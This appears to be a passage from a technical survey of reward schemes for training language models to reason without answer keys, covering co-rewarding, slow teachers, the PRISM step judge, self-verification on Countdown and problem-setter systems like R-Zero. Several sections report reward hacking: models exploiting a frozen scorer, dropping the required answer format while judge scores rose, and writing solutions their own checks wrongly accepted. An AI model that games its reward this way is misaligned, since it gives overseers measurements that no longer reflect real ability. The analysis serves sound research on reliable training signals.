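Suppose most responses to "add the whole numbers from 1 to 20" end in 210, but most responses to a reworded version about rows of seats end in 190. Ordinary majority voting, done separately for each wording, would reinforce both answers. Co-rewarding rewards responses to the original for giving 190 and responses to the reworded version for giving 210. This swap stops the model from settling on a different answer for each wording. But if the model makes the same mistake on both versions, the method reinforces the mistake.

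The second version of the method takes the votes from a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the model:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × model

With α at 0.99, the teacher would close about 63 per cent of its distance from an unchanging model in 100 updates. In practice α rises during training, so the teacher follows the model quickly at first and more slowly later. A third version combines the teacher with the rewritten questions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B after training on MATH, in per cent:

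| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 3.8 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 15.7 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 15.8 |
| Rewritten questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 13.3 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 17.2 |

The gains over ordinary votes are small on MATH500 and larger on GSM8K, and the AIME scores are slightly lower. The GSM8K scores are weak evidence about reasoning. A model that solves 72 per cent of competition problems should not fail most school word problems, so before training it was probably losing marks for how it wrote or ended its answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that their runs stayed stable while those using the other internal rewards collapsed.

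The slow teacher is a compromise between a frozen scorer, which Zhao and colleagues' model learned to exploit, and a scorer that changes with the model, which did not keep later runs stable. Because the teacher lags behind the model, a sudden shortcut earns less reward, but the teacher also comes to do anything the model does for long enough.

### A judge of reasoning steps

Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a second model that does not learn from the one in training. Their judge, GenPRM-7B, reads a response, reasons about each step, and gives the probability that the step is right. The trainer takes the lowest of these probabilities and combines it with a probability for the whole response, using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of two numbers. If the steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the whole response scores 0.6, the reward is

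2 × 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.4

One bad step lowers the reward even if the other steps look good. The trainer turns this reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group's rewards, does the same for self-certainty, and adds the two, weighting the self-certainty advantage.

Ghimire and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for six passes through MATH, about 300 updates, and tested the final model. The scores are in per cent:

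| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva-Math (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| Judge alone | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| Judge and self-certainty | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 |
| True answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 |

The combination ended far ahead of Intuitor and close to training on true answers. The paper reports an average improvement of 34 per cent over Intuitor, but this figure matches the average difference in percentage points across three tests and two models. Most of that difference comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, on which Intuitor had collapsed. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems, the combination beat Intuitor by 38 points on GSM8K but by only 3 on MATH500 and 1 on Minerva-Math.

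When the judge was used on its own, its scores kept rising while measured accuracy dropped, because the model had stopped putting its final answer in the required box. The answer checker gives an unboxed answer no credit, but the judge did not penalize it. The mathematics may have stayed sound. Adding self-certainty fixed the problem because it strongly encourages the model to follow the expected format. This agrees with the finding that format explains much of the early gain from internal reward. The fixed judge therefore seems to have protected the reasoning, and rewarding the model's own confidence seems to have trained it to present its answers correctly.

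The judge has more than twice as many parameters as the model it grades and has to write out its reasoning for every response, which slows training. Ghimire and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge's ability limits what the model can learn. If the judge overlooks some kind of error, training does not penalize it.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

In some tasks the model can do the checking itself. He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, a solver has to try several combinations before finding 25 × 4 − 6, but anyone can check that expression quickly.

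He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then reread it under a separate prompt and marked it right or wrong, and this mark was the reward. On new puzzles, both models did much better than copies rewarded for average log-probability. The researchers did not compare this method with Intuitor or majority vote on the puzzles.

They also tracked the share of the model's marks that were correct. It fell around step 200, as the model began to write solutions that its own checking wrongly accepted, then recovered and stayed above one half. The true success rate kept rising throughout.

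A model can still learn from marks that are right only a little more than half the time if the errors are random. The dip at step 200 matters more, because errors that the model has learned to produce are not random. He and colleagues interpret the recovery as resistance to this kind of exploitation. But the puzzle's answers were trivial to check, and the recovery might not happen where checking takes real reasoning.

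They argue that outside checks keep working because a program that runs code or evaluates an expression stays equally reliable as the model improves. That is true of the program, but in this experiment the checker was the model in training, and its ability to follow instructions mattered a great deal. With either of two checking prompts, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B started above 60 per cent and passed 80, while the base version learned with only one of the prompts.

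### Why the finch has an easier job

The finch's memory of its tutor is useful because it came from a bird that could already sing and because practice does not change it. SIF, Vigor and the two combined internal rewards lack both properties. They measure how settled the model's own behaviour is, as if a finch judged its song by how steadily it could repeat it. Co-rewarding's slow teacher is like a tutor memory that gradually turns into a recording of the finch's own song.

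GenPRM-7B is the closest counterpart to the tutor's song, since it was trained elsewhere and stays fixed. But a finch has one song to copy and can compare sound with sound, while GenPRM-7B has to decide whether a step is right in a problem it may never have seen, so it can be wrong in ways that a stored song can't. The model being trained also has far more freedom than a finch to find responses that GenPRM-7B wrongly approves. In Countdown, the standard is arithmetic, which is at least as fixed as the finch's memory of the song, but the model's interpretation of that standard can change.

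### Paying for novelty

Confidence rewards favour what a model already does, so another remedy is to reward it for doing something new. According to He and colleagues' summary of the field, CoVo, the method from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, adds a curiosity term to a reward for reasoning paths that agree. But a reward for novelty can also favour nonsense. In a familiar example from research on artificial curiosity, an agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict ends up watching static on a television.

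The same thing could happen with text. A reward for novelty plus agreement would have favored both the nearly random tokens and the unchanging final answer of Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, so rewarding novelty can only help if something else removes nonsense.

One solution is to reward reasoning that makes real text easier to predict. He and colleagues describe a method called RLP, in which a model reasons before predicting the next token of an existing document. Its reward is the information that the reasoning adds, which one can write as

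gain = log₂(probability with the reasoning / probability without it)

If reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 20 to 40 per cent, the gain is 1 bit. If the next token is a random digit, no reasoning can raise its probability above 10 per cent on average, so reasoning about noise gains nothing. The document itself provides the outside check, so nobody has to mark an answer.

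### Problems that another model solves half the time

Some systems apply curiosity to the choice of problems. In R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), one model sets problems and another solves them. According to He and colleagues, the setter earns the most when the solver is about 50 per cent confident, and it loses reward for repeating itself. The solver trains on majority votes. A simple reward with this shape is

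1 − 2 × |c − 0.5|

where c is the solver's confidence. It gives 1 when c is 0.5, 0.5 when c is 0.75, and 0 when the solver is certain.

Rewarding the setter most for problems on which the solver is moderately confident resembles people's curiosity about trivia questions, which was also strongest at moderate confidence. This makes good sense when a verifier marks the answers, because questions that a model solves half the time produce the clearest training signal. It is riskier when the solver's own votes decide the marks, because a well-calibrated solver that is 50 per cent confident in its most common answer is wrong half the time. The setter is then searching for the problems whose marks are least reliable.

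The setter may also find problems that have no answer. "Guess the result of my next coin toss" keeps the solver at 50 per cent forever, and the setter can reword the question often enough to avoid the penalty for repetition. A curious person loses interest in a trivia question after hearing the answer, but here no answer ever ends the uncertainty.

Rewarding the setter for the solver's progress instead of its uncertainty would fix this problem, because the solver is right about half the time on coin tosses both before and after training, so the setter earns nothing for them. CPMobius, a system described by He and colleagues, rewards the model acting as coach for changes in the other model's performance. *Absolute Zero* (2025) takes a related approach, in which a single model sets coding tasks intended to maximise its own learning and then solves them.

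Measured progress is only as reliable as the scoring. If votes determine the scores, the question setter can earn reward with any question on which the solver's answers converge, and training on votes makes those answers converge whether or not they are right. Coding tasks are safer because running a program shows what it does.

Yang and colleagues list two dangers for such systems: feedback drift, in which the marks move away from what they should measure, and curriculum collapse, in which the setter's problems stop being useful for learning. They recommend measuring the solver's ability, the accuracy of the marks and the quality of the problems separately. A setter that asked the solver to predict coin tosses would pass a check on the solver's uncertainty but fail a check on whether its problems can be solved.

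### A few true marks

It is still unclear whether occasional outside feedback can keep internal reward from drifting, as the umbrella example suggested it would in people. The two closest experiments used much more feedback than that, and neither spread a small number of true marks through a long run. Zhao and colleagues found that a pass of self-certainty training followed by a pass with true answers beat two passes with true answers. The combination in *PRISM* had a judge mark every response.

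Simple arithmetic suggests that a small number of marks from an answer key would not be enough if they only replaced some of the internal rewards. In the earlier calculation, 30 per cent of votes were wrong, the errors were as coherent as the true changes, and misdirection stayed at 0.30 of the true update however large the batch was. If the trainer used an answer key for a random tenth of the questions, 27 per cent of the marks would still be wrong, and misdirection would fall only to 0.27. The trainer would have to give the answer-key marks much more weight or reserve them for questions on which the model was most likely to be confidently wrong.

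True answers could be more useful for deciding when to stop training than as an added reward. Lu and colleagues checked validation accuracy every ten updates, so they could have stopped their self-certainty run near its peak and kept most of the gain. An experiment could test this by training two copies of a model with the same internal reward and setting aside the same small set of true answers for each. One copy would also train on those answers, while the trainer would use them for the other copy only to decide when to stop.
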